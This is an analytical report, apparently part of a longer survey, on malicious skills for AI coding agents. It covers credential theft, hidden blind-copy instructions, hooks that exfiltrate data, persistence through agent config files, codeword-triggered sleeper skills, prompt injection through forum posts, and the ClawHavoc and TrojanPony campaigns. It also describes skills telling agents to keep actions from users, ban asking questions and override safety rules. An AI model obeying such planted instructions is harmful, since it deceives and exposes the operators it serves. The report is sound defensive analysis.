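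The paper treats this link as a sign of intent, but the numbers only weakly support this. All 157 skills are malicious, so the table can't show whether the combination separates malicious skills from benign ones. The paper also gives a p-value of 0.020, meaning that an association this strong would arise by chance about one time in fifty. It states that the result survives a correction for testing many pairs of patterns, but 0.020 is well above the corrected threshold of about 0.0005 for the 91 pairs it mentions.

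The 43 skills that collect credentials without sending data out are also puzzling, because the paper says its authors confirmed a credential-collecting skill only after they saw credentials leave the test environment. Perhaps a second, downloaded program sent the data, or the reviewers recorded the transfer under another label.

Undocumented behaviour is probably a better guide to intent. In 115 of the 157 skills, the authors found what they call shadow features, which are capabilities that nobody could infer from the public description. The most common were undocumented network addresses.

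### The publisher of 85 brand imitations

The publisher of 85 of those 157 skills imitated a different commercial brand in each one, across 15 industries. *MalSkillBench*, which examined the same data independently, counts 86 skills and mentions imitations of Spotify, DocuSign, LinkedIn and Apple Music.

The publisher worked from a template, so every skill contained the same 26 lines of reassuring text, including the slogan "Your credentials, your choice" and a promise that credentials are "never transmitted". The skills also downloaded and ran a script from an outside server. An operator's losses depended on what that script contained when it ran, and the skill's own files did not show this. The promise was no evidence of safety, though it may well have reassured people who read it before installing.

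This publisher's skills also skew the statistics in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. They account for 370 of the 632 labelled problems and at least 83 of the 101 credential-collecting skills in the table above. Near-identical copies are not independent observations, so the odds ratio of 2.24 may largely reflect how one template varied from brand to brand.

#### Data Thieves and Agent Hijackers

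The paper divides attackers into two types. The 110 "Data Thieves" are skills that download and run outside code but do not override the agent's instructions. The 16 "Agent Hijackers" override those instructions but do not download and run outside code. Another eight skills do both, and 23 do neither. The two methods occur together much less often than chance would predict (odds ratio 0.11), from which the paper infers two distinct attack strategies.

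The names "Data Thief" and "Agent Hijacker" are somewhat misleading because the paper defines the types by method. A skill counts as a Data Thief if it runs downloaded code, whether or not anyone saw it steal data. An Agent Hijacker can also steal data. For example, a few sentences of instructions are enough for an email skill to secretly copy every message to an outsider.

The split may also be largely due to the brand imitator, since nearly all of its 85 skills run downloaded code. If none of those 85 overrides the agent's instructions, the odds ratio among the other 72 skills is about 0.4, which could be chance in such a small group. The two types usefully describe how an attack can work, but the evidence that they represent two separate populations of attackers is much weaker.

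### Redirecting the agent's traffic

Some skills obtain data without searching for it. Plan Refine, also in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, redirects all of the agent's requests for Claude models to an outside server, and a different model answers them. The skill also turns off the agent's permission checks.

An agent has to send the model any material the model will work on, so the server's owner receives the operator's prompts, code and business documents during normal use. An operator who watched only for scripts that open password files or upload archives would miss this, because the agent collects the data itself and sends it out over its connection to the model. The changed server address is the visible sign, but it does not prove theft, since companies often route model requests through their own gateways. Whoever runs the server also controls the replies and could use them to steer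 what the agent does next.

Etteib and colleagues describe a narrower case, in which a stock-analysis skill sends all its requests through a proxy, an intermediate server whose address and login details are written into the skill. They class this as credential theft because the proxy's owner could read the queries and any login tokens in them, and alter the answers.

That is true for unencrypted requests. If the connection to the data provider is encrypted in the normal way, the proxy exposes which service the skill contacts and how much data passes, but not the contents. A skill might also use a proxy for innocent reasons, such as getting around a provider's regional limits. The case for malice is weaker here than for Plan Refine, where the outside server is the endpoint of the connection and receives everything in readable form.

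### Code and instructions as carriers

Two findings about where harmful material is found seem to conflict. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, 84.2% of the labelled problems (532 of 632) are in SKILL.md and only 8.5% are in script files. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found malicious code in all 76 of their confirmed skills and prompt injection in 91%.

Both can be true because the first study counts problems and the second counts skills. Suppose every skill in a collection has three harmful passages in SKILL.md and one harmful script. By the first method, 75% of the problems are in SKILL.md. By the second, 100% of the skills contain malicious code and 100% contain prompt injection.

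SKILL.md is a text file, but many include commands for the agent to run, and a harmful command there counts towards the 84.2%. Only 209 of the 632 problems belong to the categories that the paper calls instruction-level, such as overriding safety rules or telling the agent to keep something from the user. Even if all 209 were in SKILL.md, at least 323 problems of other kinds would be there too, such as running a remote script or collecting credentials. That is more than half of the total. The paper infers that attackers face a low technical barrier, comparable to that of a phishing email. This may be right, but it doesn't follow from the 84.2%, which is only the share of problems found in SKILL.md.

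The figures from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues show how often each of the team's detectors matched, and the 76 cannot include a malicious skill that every detector missed.

Definitions of prompt injection also differ. *MalSkillBench* describes prompt injection as nearly absent from its 703 skills, most of which tell the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. But it also uses a skill of this kind as an example of prompt injection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues define the term as hidden or deceptive instructions outside a skill's stated purpose, which could easily include a fake prerequisite. The two studies may therefore be describing much the same skills.

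An attacker has reason to use both text and code. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that the text prepares the agent to accept code that a person would normally reject, and the code then does what text alone cannot. A reviewer may need to read both, since Chen and colleagues found that 397 of 520 skills that leaked credentials (76.3%) could be recognised only by reading the text and code together. Another 107 could be recognised from the code alone and 16 from the text alone.

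### Deliberate theft and accidental leaks

Chen and colleagues attribute 437 of those 520 skills to negligence and 83 to malice. Their study is the most useful source on the difference between the two because they looked for exposed credentials first and judged intent afterwards.

The researchers randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills that were on SkillsMP on 12 February 2026. Searches for credential-related words and code narrowed the sample to 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate in a container with Claude Code and fake credentials that carried a unique marker, so they could trace any leak to the skill that caused it. They tested each skill three times with an ordinary request and three times with hostile text in the material it read, such as a web page containing a request for the access key. They kept a skill if it showed signs of a leak in at least two ordinary runs or one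 hostile run.

This left 1,427 skills. Three authors compared each skill's documentation with its behaviour and classed 907 as benign, 437 as vulnerable and 83 as malicious. The vulnerable and malicious skills together make up 3.1% of the sample. The malicious skills alone make up 0.49%, more than twice the 0.19% that the January survey found on the same registry. The later study tested for longer and used hostile text, which may explain part of the difference.

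The 437 vulnerable skills contained 1,371 separate problems:

| Cause of the accidental leak | Problems | Skills affected |
|---|---|---|
| Printing secrets in a script's output | 1,007 | 352 |
| Writing secrets into the published files | 249 | 107 |
| Passing secrets in commands or web addresses | 110 | 77 |
| Leaving secrets in temporary or history files | 5 | 5 |

Printing accounts for 73.5% of the accidental problems, or 59% if the 337 problems in malicious skills are included. The paper sometimes wrongly gives 73.5% as the share of all problems. Usually, the skill's author added a line of code to check a login during testing and forgot to remove it. An ordinary program would print the token on the author's own screen, but a skill's output goes into the model's context, so anyone who can get the agent to read their text can try to make it repeat the token. One skill for Google's office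 applications printed two kinds of login token this way.

In an accident of this sort, a script has collected the secret, but an attacker still has to supply the request and usually a way to send the secret out. The paper describes 89.6% of affected skills as exploitable, which means only that 466 of the 520 exposed a credential somewhere while running, most often in printed output. Only 68 skills, or 0.4% of the sample, actively sent credentials to an address that an attacker controlled.

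Secrets in published files are different because the victim is usually the author. For example, one web-scraping skill contained its developer's session cookie, which any reader could use. The researchers found signs of AI-assisted programming in 72% of these cases and suggest that coding assistants spread the habit. They don't give the share for skills without exposed secrets, so the figure may only reflect how most skills are now written.

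Malicious skills also contain embedded secrets, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found in 32% of the skills they confirmed as malicious. They report that some of these secrets were used to log in to the servers that received stolen data. An embedded key can therefore be the author's mistake or part of the attack.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* describes a skill called Lark Agent, which came with working credentials that connected the operator's agent to someone else's workspace, and interprets it as a trap. A careless developer who forgot to remove a personal configuration file could have published much the same thing. In either case, the operator's data might have ended up in a stranger's workspace.

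Some skills send data to an outsider as part of how they work, without making this clear. *SkillPrivus* (2026), a study of privacy harms in skills, examines one that offers to let users ask questions about their Apple Health data. It sends the user's question and an access key to a company not named in its description. The address is in the body of SKILL.md, so an operator who read the whole file would find it. This looks more like poor disclosure than theft, but the operator may not know the company receiving the health question.

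Another skill in the same study copies the user's entire Chrome browsing history to a folder that every account on the computer can read, and never deletes the copy. The skill doesn't send the data off the computer, but any other user or program on it could take the file.

Removing a leaking skill does not always end the exposure. SkillsMP removed all 83 malicious skills after Chen and colleagues reported them, and developers fixed 91.6% of the cases with secrets in published files. But the same secrets remained in more than 50 forks, which are copies of a project kept under other people's accounts. Deleting a secret from the original does not remove it from the forks, and it keeps working until its owner revokes it.

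## Recovered skills that trigger other tools or alter ordinary actions

Some recovered skills cause harm by altering an action the operator requested. The clearest example is an email skill in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. The skill contains instructions for the agent to add an outside address to the blind-copy (BCC) field of outgoing email without asking the operator or mentioning it in conversation. According to the paper, the skill needs no script or server connection of its own because the operator's mail tool sends the email.

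### An email with a hidden recipient

Suppose an operator asks the agent to email October's sales summary to two managers. The paper describes the skill's text but no particular victim, so the table shows what would happen if the model followed that text.

| Step | What the operator asked for | What the agent does | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The summary, sent to two managers | Reads the request | Their own words |
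| Choice of skill | Nothing specific | Picks the email skill from its description and reads SKILL.md, including the blind-copy rule | At most a notice that the skill has loaded |
| Call to the mail tool | An email to two people | Enters both managers, the text and the attachment, and a third address in the blind-copy field | The third address, if the program displays the whole call |
| Reply | Confirmation | Reports that the email went to both managers | A true statement that omits the third recipient |

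The first step that goes wrong is the call to the mail tool. Until then, the agent has correctly chosen an email skill to send an email and loaded its instructions, as it would with any skill. If the agent program asks for approval before the call and displays every field, the operator can notice the extra address. An operator who approved the mail tool in advance may not get this prompt.

People usually check a finished task by looking for what they asked for. Here, both managers have the email, the text is right and the attachment opens. Neither manager can see the third recipient, who was blind-copied. The mail tool correctly reports that the email was sent. The model has the third address in its context, but the skill instructs it not to mention this. If the user asks whether the task worked, the truthful answer is yes. Only the record of the tool call or of the sent message would show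 the extra recipient.

*MMSkillRisk* (2026) tests agents with misleading text and images in skills. Four of its five kinds of attack are meant to leave the requested work intact, and the fifth is meant to damage it.

The paper on the email skill is inconsistent about which messages the skill copies. The text mentions all emails, but the printed sample copies only those with several recipients, and the authors say they wrote their printed samples to illustrate patterns. Under the narrower rule, an operator who first tested the skill by sending an email to their own address would find nothing wrong, even in the sent folder.

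The skill may also expose what customers and colleagues write to the operator by quoting their words in a reply to a stranger. The paper lists these contacts among the people the skill harms, although they never installed it.

#### The same trick in a tool server

A tool server did much the same thing in September 2025. The package, postmark-mcp, let agents send email through a commercial mail service. Koi, the security company that later audited ClawHub, found that version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied every message to the developer. Fifteen earlier versions had worked normally. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, also dates the change to version 1.0.16.

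The two cases look alike to the operator, but the extra recipient is added at different points. In postmark-mcp, the server's code added it every time, after the agent had made its call, so the agent's own record would list only the people the operator named. With the email skill, the model writes the address into the call itself, so the address appears in the agent's record, and the attack fails whenever the model ignores the skill's instruction.

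Koi estimated that postmark-mcp was copying between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that a fifth were in active use by separate organisations, and assumed that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails daily. Koi presents the estimate as a guess. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, a notice from Thailand's national computer emergency team, puts total downloads before removal at just over 1,643, barely more than Koi's figure for a single week. Nobody seems to have counted the emails that reached the developer.

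#### What a recovered sample leaves out

Recovered skills usually come with even less information about harm. Researchers who find a skill on a registry can read its instructions and run it in a sandbox, but the evidence of loss is in victims' mailboxes and on the attacker's server. The email skill shows that someone tried to copy other people's correspondence, but the paper doesn't report how many operators installed it, how often models followed its instructions or what the attacker received.

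The available samples probably also underrepresent altered actions. In the January survey, human reviewers saw a skill only if it did something visibly suspicious in the sandbox. A skill that only changed one figure in a sales summary would not have reached them, so the lack of such a sample is weak evidence that nobody has published one.

### Altered advice and invisible text

Some skills change what the agent tells people. In *OpenClaw's Skill Marketplace and the Emerging AI Supply Chain Threat* (2026), Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, describes a skill called money-radar that offers to compare brokerages, banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and money-transfer services for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore.

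The skill requires the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from an outside website before answering any question. Each product comes with a link that identifies the referrer, and the skill tells the agent to always use those links. An operator who asks where to open a brokerage account gets a reasonable-looking recommendation, but the agent picks it from a list that the publisher controls and can change at any time.

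Referral links are common on comparison websites, and a customer who follows one may pay no more than anyone else. Unit 42 documents the instruction and the list, but doesn't report any customer choosing a worse product because of them. The website had already appeared in attacks that tamper with text people copy and paste, which strengthens Unit 42's case for malice. Still, the documented behavior is closer to undisclosed advertising than to stealing email.

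Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found two skills on ClawHub that insert hidden Unicode characters into everything the agent sends and try to persuade it to ignore its safety rules. ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks*, a catalogue of 19 ways to attack through skills, explains that some Unicode characters are invisible to people but readable by models. A message could therefore look normal to its sender and human recipient while carrying extra text for the recipient's agent.

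Beurer-Kellner and colleagues don't report what the hidden characters spelled out. They list the skills among their 76 confirmed malicious ones, but note that the first has "no malicious action per se". They identify no victim or stolen data, so the label seems to be based on the concealment and the attempt to weaken the agent's safety rules.

### Side effects of a correct result

Other skills don't change the result but take an extra action while producing it. *Do Not Mention This to the User* found a near-copy of a legitimate presentation skill, with 487 lines instead of the original 484. The added lines instruct the agent to run a script, described as a backup script, on the user's file. The attacker also added this script to the skill's folder, and it uploads the file to an outside server. The data then takes the same path as in the thefts described earlier.

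The operator gets a proper presentation, made by instructions that somebody else wrote carefully and that still work. Someone reading the altered skill would also need to be suspicious of a backup, which is a sensible thing to do with a file before or after editing it. Placing the copy beside the original would expose the three lines at once, but an operator who finds only the copy has nothing to compare it with. (The dataset also contains a skill called pptx, which is a different sample. It opens a connection every 30 seconds that lets an outsider control the computer.)

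VirusTotal describes a weather skill with a similar structure, separate from the key-stealing one discussed earlier. Its suggested command displays the correct forecast for London, then adds the publisher's key to the list of keys the computer accepts for remote login. Deleting the skill would not remove this key. The command also hides any error message, so the operator sees the same forecast whether or not the key was added.

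The publisher could then log in only if the computer accepts remote logins and is reachable from outside, and many of the minimal containers in which people run agents meet neither condition. VirusTotal calls the skill a proof of concept but considers its intent clear. The sample is good evidence that someone tried to get lasting access, but there is very little evidence in it that the attempt succeeded.

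A third skill from the same article, better-polymarket, does its harm even earlier. It has more than 460 lines of working code for looking up prediction-market odds. A function that appears to prepare the program for use fetches a command from an outside server and gives an outsider a live command line on the operator's machine. The function runs before the program reads the user's request, even if the agent only runs the script to see its help text. An operator could therefore trigger it just by asking the agent how the skill works. The connection can also stay open after the agent has finished.

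For this skill, VirusTotal contacted the attacker's server and retrieved the command it supplied, a step researchers often don't take. This confirms what the skill would have done to a machine at the time, but not how many machines it reached.

### Hooks that watch every tool call

The email and presentation skills affect the tasks they claim to help with, but a skill that installs hooks can affect much more than that. Claude Code can run hooks when a session starts or ends, when the user submits a request, and before and after nearly every tool call. According to Anthropic, each hook receives a structured description of the event and can inspect it, take an action and return a decision. A hook can be a command on the operator's computer or a web address that receives the description directly.

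*Do Not Mention This to the User* describes a skill called Hooks Automation. Its hooks monitored each action before the agent took it, sent the result to outside servers afterwards, and copied out the agent's memory when the session ended. If the agent opened a contract or searched a customer database, the results sent out could include the contract's text or the customer records. The operator would have requested both actions, and both would have worked normally.

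The agent program runs the hooks itself, so the model may have no information about the copy, and asking it what it did would not help. According to ramimac.me, hooks can also run in the background without slowing the agent or showing any sign that they are sending data.

Hooks also have ordinary uses. Anthropic's *Claude Code power user customization* suggests them for tidying code after an edit, recording changes to files, and blocking dangerous commands before they run. A company might also use one to send a record of every tool call to its own security team, which would look almost identical to what this skill did. The two differ in who owns the server and whether the operator agreed to it. A skill's name doesn't help tell them apart, since honest skills can have the same name and the paper withholds the repositories of its samples.

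The paper mentions two further skills that stay inactive until a particular codeword arrives through the hook system, and compares them to sleeper cells. An operator who tried one before relying on it would see only a working skill, as would a researcher whose test never supplied the codeword. The paper does not describe anyone sending the codeword to a victim.

### Changes that remain after the skill is gone

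An agent normally begins each session without the previous conversation, but many agent programs load certain text files every time. OpenClaw reads SOUL.md for the agent's personality and AGENTS.md for rules for its behavior. A line in either file can therefore affect every later task, whichever skill the agent uses.

VirusTotal found a ClawHub skill, devinism, presented as the first AI religion and a "benign memetic virus" that demonstrates how ideas spread between agents. Its installer copies the skill into the local folder and adds reminders to SOUL.md and AGENTS.md, so the skill's ideas enter the agent's context at the start of each session.

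Deleting the skill's folder may leave those reminders behind, so the agent could still follow the skill publisher's instructions when an operator later asks for a routine email. The operator would find no harmful program running and no unusual network traffic, because the only change is a few sentences in a text file that the agent is supposed to obey.

Other agents have files with the same weakness. ramimac.me gives the example of CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code reads in future sessions, and *Weaponizing autonomy*, an article from the security vendor ThreatDown, gives MEMORY.md. ThreatDown points out that the agent has no reason to treat a malicious line in such a file as foreign, because it looks like part of the agent's normal configuration. Repair therefore requires removing any such lines as well as the malicious skill.

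The devinism sample is better evidence of the method than of an attack. Its reminders spread a joke religion, and VirusTotal's more alarming examples, such as an instruction to always run commands without asking, are hypothetical uses of the method. An installer that writes itself into an agent's permanent instructions is still a serious intrusion if the operator didn't expect it, but much of devinism's purpose is stated openly.

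#### A disputed case

VirusTotal's other persistence sample, wake-up, is harder to classify. It presents itself as a collective consciousness for agents. It adds a file of instructions that the agent processes every four hours, telling it to contact the publisher's website, upload pieces of text and check for updates. The skill also directs the agent to recruit other agents, and counts how many each one brings in.

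VirusTotal thinks the current version may be an art project or a social experiment, though a dangerous one. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 OpenClaw skills, instead classifies it as one of 49 likely malicious skills because it fills the agent's memory with attacker-controlled content.

Both readings fit what the skill does. The operator of a company's support agent would have good reason to object if the agent began promoting a stranger's skill to customers, whatever the publisher intended. But the behaviour alone does not establish that the publisher wants to hurt anyone, so it seems best to treat wake-up as a confirmed case of altered behaviour without assuming malice.

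Lasting changes to the computer are more clearly associated with malicious skills. In the survey by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 39.5% of the confirmed malicious skills triggered a detector for changes to system services, such as adding a program that starts automatically, compared with 7.6% for ClawHub as a whole. The detector also flags legitimate software that has to run in the background, and a match doesn't prove that the change took effect.

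### Unintended tool chains

A skill can cause serious harm without containing any dangerous tool. If an agent can only read spreadsheets, the worst a text-only spreadsheet skill can do is produce a wrong summary. If the agent can also access the operator's mailbox, the same skill files can direct it to search old messages and send the results to someone. If the agent is also connected to a payment service, the same files put money at risk too.

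A reviewer who looks only at the skill therefore can't say how much damage it could do, because that depends on everything else the operator has connected, often for unrelated reasons. Doubling an agent's tools from 10 to 20 raises the number of possible three-call sequences from 1,000 to 8,000, counting repeats. Most of these sequences are harmless or pointless, but each new tool increases what every skill already installed could make the agent do.

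In a demonstration, the security company Mitiga built a skill that made Claude Code send phishing messages to a user's colleagues on Slack, the workplace messaging service. The agent used a Slack connection that the user had already set up, so the messages came from the user's real account and had the user's credibility. The demonstration is not evidence that anyone has done the same to a real company.

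#### Recovered chains

*We Audited the OpenClaw Marketplace. We Found a Trojan* (Ben Moha, 2026) describes a recovered reminder skill, RememberAll, whose hidden instructions make the agent install a second package, secure-sync. That package collects access keys and settings files, then sends them to an outsider through a public notification service.

Each of these steps can be normal for an agent. Agents install packages, read settings files so that programs can log in, and send notifications. The chain is wrong because setting a reminder requires almost none of these steps. A list of forbidden tools is therefore a clumsy solution, since banning every tool in the chain would make the agent much less useful.

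Two financial skills show how hard it can be to decide what the operator requested. *ClawdPwned* reports that the first, buy-anything, harvests full credit card details and makes purchases on its own. Any shopping skill has to handle a card and place orders, so the central questions are whether the buyer approved each purchase and where the card details went.

The other is letssendit, which Unit 42 describes as a scheme to profit from launches of a cryptocurrency token. Agents with the skill paid money into the publisher's wallet. Once enough agents had joined, the publisher would buy the token at its lowest price before giving any to them. The publisher would then sell to people who mistook the coordinated activity for real demand.

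Unit 42 calls this fraud, but an operator who installed letssendit may have wanted to join a token launch. In that case, the operator at least partly requested the payment, and the hidden part was the publisher's advantage. The largest losses could also fall on later buyers who had never used an agent. Unit 42 refers to several confirmed launches but doesn't estimate anyone's losses.

#### Chains across several skills

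An attack may also use a chain of several skills. *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (2026) notes that all the skills in a session share one context, so the model trusts one skill's output as input when it uses the next. In laboratory tests reported in *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (2026), chains of malicious skills produced the attacker's chosen action in 512 of 690 attempts. An agent could deliver a requested summary while deleting the original file, which the user had told it to keep.

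Operators may not see every step when an agent hands part of a task to a subagent, a second agent that works separately and reports back. According to ramimac.me, a subagent's tool calls in Claude Code don't appear in the main conversation, where the user sees only a summary. A chain of eight calls could be summarized there as a sentence saying the research is complete.

### A skill that forbids questions

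A careful agent that finds an odd instruction may stop and ask its user about it. To prevent this, a skill called Slack Bridge, also from *Do Not Mention This to the User*, bans the tool that Claude Code uses to ask the user questions. The paper concludes that the ban lets the skill operate covertly.

A skill might tell the agent to email a report to an address the user never mentioned. If the agent can ask questions, it might check the address with the user, who would then learn about the email before it was sent. If it can't, it has to guess or give up. The ban on questions probably does not switch off the program's own permission prompts, which appear whether or not the model asks anything, but those prompts don't help with tools the user has already approved.

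The evidence of malice is weaker here than for the email skill. The paper reports the ban but no covert action resulting from it, and such a ban can have an innocent reason. MCP Market, a directory of agent extensions, lists a Slack bridge that sends the agent's questions to the user's phone during long jobs. A skill like that might well include an instruction not to ask questions on a screen that nobody is watching. The listing may be unrelated to the sample, but it shows that a ban on one way of asking is hard to interpret without knowing whether another way replaces it.

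Instructions to keep things from the user are harder to excuse. The paper's malicious skills contain 20 of them, along with 12 instructions to act without consulting anyone and 33 passages of coercive language. These figures count passages, so one skill can contribute several. One skill, AI Truthfulness Enforcer, is presented as a safety tool, so people worried about unreliable AI would be among the most likely to install it. It contains five separate attempts to override the agent's other instructions.

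### Honest skills that follow hostile text

An agent can take the same harmful actions even when the skill's publisher did nothing wrong. For example, a skill might collect and summarise public forum posts about a company's product. An attacker writes a post containing instructions for any agent that reads it. When the operator asks for the week's summary, the skill retrieves the posts as it should, but the model wrongly treats the attacker's text as instructions to follow. If the agent can also open the customer list and send email, it may send the list to the attacker and then deliver a good summary.

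The attack needs three things that are each useful by themselves:

- private data that the agent can read, in this case the customer list
- text from a source that outsiders can write to, such as the forum
- a way to send data out, such as the mail tool

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this combination the lethal trifecta. A hijacked agent without the private data has nothing confidential to reveal, and without the outside text the attacker has no way to hijack the agent. If the agent can't send anything out, the attacker can still spoil the summary but can't receive the customer list. The three parts can also come from three different publishers, none of whom could have seen the danger by examining only their own product.

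The forum skill is not malicious, because its author wrote no harmful instruction and the attacker never changed its files. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on skills, treats this case separately from malicious skills and warns that it bypasses checks on the skill's trustworthiness. Someone could read every line of the skill and correctly find nothing wrong. Deleting the skill would not solve the problem either, since the hostile post would remain for the next skill that reads the forum.

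This exposure is much more common than confirmed malice. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues flagged about one in six ClawHub skills for using untrusted outside content, but describe many of them as benign by design. The flag marks skills that an attacker could try to steer, but doesn't measure how often anyone has tried. In many cases, the agent may have no private data to lose or no way to send it.

ClawHub's *Email* is a security page for an ordinary email skill, which can be compared with the hidden-recipient skill. According to a May 2026 VirusTotal review on the page, the skill's script can attach any file on the computer. The reviewer calls this suspicious because hostile input could make the agent send private files to an attacker, but finds no malicious intent in the code. The page's overall result is a pass.

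An email skill must be able to attach files, so the weakness is hard to remove without removing that function. The malicious email skill needed only a few sentences of text, so a reader who judged the two skills by how dangerous their code looked could easily misidentify the malicious one.

The skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, updates itself without supervision. Every few hours, it checks the Moltbook website for a new version and replaces its own instructions with the text it downloads. Operators who install the skill therefore accept instructions that have not been written yet. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that whoever runs the site could use these updates to take control of the agents of all 1.5 million users, though they do not accuse Moltbook of having done so. Unlike a forum post, the downloaded text is meant to be instructions, so an agent that followed it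 would be working as designed.

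## Campaigns in the field and skills that change after review

The largest known campaign of malicious skills, ClawHavoc, relied mainly on persuading people to install malware themselves. It began on ClawHub at the end of January 2026, when anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there. Later campaigns copied popular skills instead, and some of those copies were harmless when a registry first listed them.

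### ClawHavoc

Antiy dates the first malicious upload to 27 January. A few more followed over the next two days. On 31 January, seven accounts published 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from one account, hightower6eu. Koi (2026) disclosed the campaign the next day, after auditing all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. It wrote up the audit in the voice of an OpenClaw agent, but says a human researcher, Oren Yomtov, checked every finding.

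Koi sorted the malicious skills by what they claimed to be:

| Claimed purpose | Skills |
|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency wallet tools | 111 |
| YouTube utilities | 57 |
| Finance and social media tools | 51 |
| Bots for Polymarket, a prediction market | 34 |
| Imitations of ClawHub's own tool | 29 |
| Automatic updaters | 28 |
| Google Workspace connections | 17 |
| Ethereum fee trackers | 15 |
| Finders of "lost" Bitcoin | 3 |

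These add up to 345, but Koi reports 341 malicious skills, so it probably counted a few twice. Many were the same skill under slightly different names.

#### The fake installation steps

Nearly all the skills used the same trick. Their documentation, which Antiy thinks was probably written by an AI, ran to 500–700 lines and described the features in convincing detail. The attackers then claimed, in a section headed "Prerequisites" or "Setup", that the skill needed a helper program. They gave Windows users a download link and Mac users a command to paste into Terminal, the Mac program for running typed commands.

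On Windows, the helper was a trojan that records keystrokes, and on a Mac it was the malware Atomic Stealer, or AMOS. Criminals rent AMOS for $500 to $1,000 a month, according to Koi. It displays a fake password prompt and steals saved browser passwords, login keys, Telegram sessions and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

An operator could fall for this without opening SKILL.md. In an example from Snyk, the agent downloads the skill, reads the instructions, and tells the user that it needs a certain utility, with a link to the installer. Trend Micro, another security company, describes the agent as a trusted intermediary. The agent accurately relays the documentation, and the operator receives the request from their own assistant, partway through a task they asked for.

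Sandboxing the agent or requiring it to ask before each tool call will not stop a command that the operator pastes into an ordinary terminal window. Those controls matter more for the skills Unit 42 describes from the same period, which told the agent to carry out the fake step itself.

The AMOS variant that Trend Micro analysed does not collect the type of settings file where OpenClaw users often keep their agent's access keys. It steals Apple's password store, data from the password manager KeePass and the user's documents. So the attackers seem to have been more interested in users' accounts than in their agents. The key-stealing weather skill described earlier did target the agent's settings, but Koi lists both it and better-polymarket among six skills outside the main campaign.

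Removing the skill does not undo the theft, so Antiy advises changing every password and token connected with OpenClaw. The variant Trend Micro examined leaves nothing running after a restart, but Unit 42 found updater skills from the same wave that scheduled a recurring job, which kept the attacker connected after the skill was removed.

OpenSourceMalware (2026), a group that tracks malicious software packages, needed only a few minutes to find its first malicious address, and found many in plain text in the first paragraph of SKILL.md. The addresses therefore seem only modestly hidden, though Antiy writes that the attackers "cleverly concealed" them. Antiy's other explanation is more persuasive: people who set up AI tools are used to installing extra components, so another one doesn't seem strange.

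In another campaign, FakeGit, attackers presented malicious GitHub projects as skills and tool servers. The security company Island reports that Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT found such projects during its tests without anyone giving them a link. An agent looking for a new capability could then pass the attacker's installation instructions to its user, so an operator could receive a fake skill without ever browsing a registry.

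#### Why the counts differ

Three totals circulate for malicious skills on ClawHub in February:

| Count | Source and date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 341 | Koi, 1 February | Malicious skills among the 2,857 in its audit |
| 1,184 | Antiy, 5 February | Malicious packages that had ever appeared on ClawHub |
| 824 | Koi, 16 February | Koi's total after the registry had passed 10,700 skills |

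The count of 1,184 is eleven days older than the count of 824, so 341, 824 and 1,184 are not successive stages of growth. Antiy searched the registry's history, so its total includes packages that ClawHub had already deleted. Koi started from the skills then available and doesn't say whether its later total includes removed ones. Both companies list some of the same skills, such as base-agent and bybit-agent, so adding their counts would count some skills twice.

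None of the three counts covers ClawHavoc alone. Koi attributes 335 of its first 341 skills to the campaign but does not say how many of the 824 belong to it. Antiy's total of 1,184 packages covers twelve accounts, two of which uploaded 1,067 (90%). Antiy says the relationships between the attackers need further analysis. The counts are compatible if a few hundred malicious skills were available at the start of February and attackers had uploaded more than a thousand in total by 5 February.

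### The clawdhub skill and its return

Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes how one skill was removed and then returned. An account called zaycv published a skill named clawhub, presented as the registry's official command-line tool. The description promised faster publishing, an offer aimed at people who write skills. The skill included the usual fake installation step and had been downloaded 7,743 times when a Snyk researcher identified it on 2 February.

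ClawHub removed the skill on 3 February. Later that day another Snyk researcher found it back on the registry as clawdhub1. The new listing did not keep the old download count, but it had nearly 100 installations and was still available when Snyk published its warning on 4 February. The name was plausible because OpenClaw had been called Clawdbot until a few days earlier, and the automated account that recorded uploads still had "clawdhub" in its name.

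This was almost certainly part of ClawHavoc, although Snyk describes it as a targeted campaign. Koi's list of 341 includes the clawhub skill, Antiy attributes 19 malicious packages to zaycv, and Koi and Snyk traced the Mac malware to the same server. Counting clawdhub and ClawHavoc as separate campaigns would therefore overstate the number of attackers.

The 7,743 figure counts downloads of the skill's text, not infections, because the malware arrived only when someone followed the installation step. If Antiy is right that the first malicious upload was on 27 January, the skill gained all those downloads in under a week, on a registry of about 3,000 skills. That is fast enough to suspect automated downloads, which Li and colleagues report from the same campaign.

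### TrojanPony

TrojanPony, which the security company AIR disclosed on 26 November 2026, is harder for an operator to notice because the fake skills work. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), the attacker has since July published "improved" copies of popular skills and plugins for coding agents, including ponytail, agents-council and andrej-karpathy-skills. The originals are unaffected.

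Each copy works like the original but also contains a Windows program. One copy runs this program during installation, and another runs it every time the operator uses the skill's main function. The program makes Microsoft's built-in antivirus ignore certain folders and then installs a trojan called MopsStealer. The trojan survives restarts and can download further components, including one that steals passwords. Unlike a ClawHavoc victim, the operator may never see an odd request to install something.

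AIR counted 487 affected public repositories on 26 November. IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the breakdown:

| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Surviving forks of the malicious skills | 413 |
| Repositories tied to a fake PC version of the game GTA VI | 51 |
| Legitimate repositories that the attacker had hijacked | 20 |
| Fake AI desktop applications | 3 |

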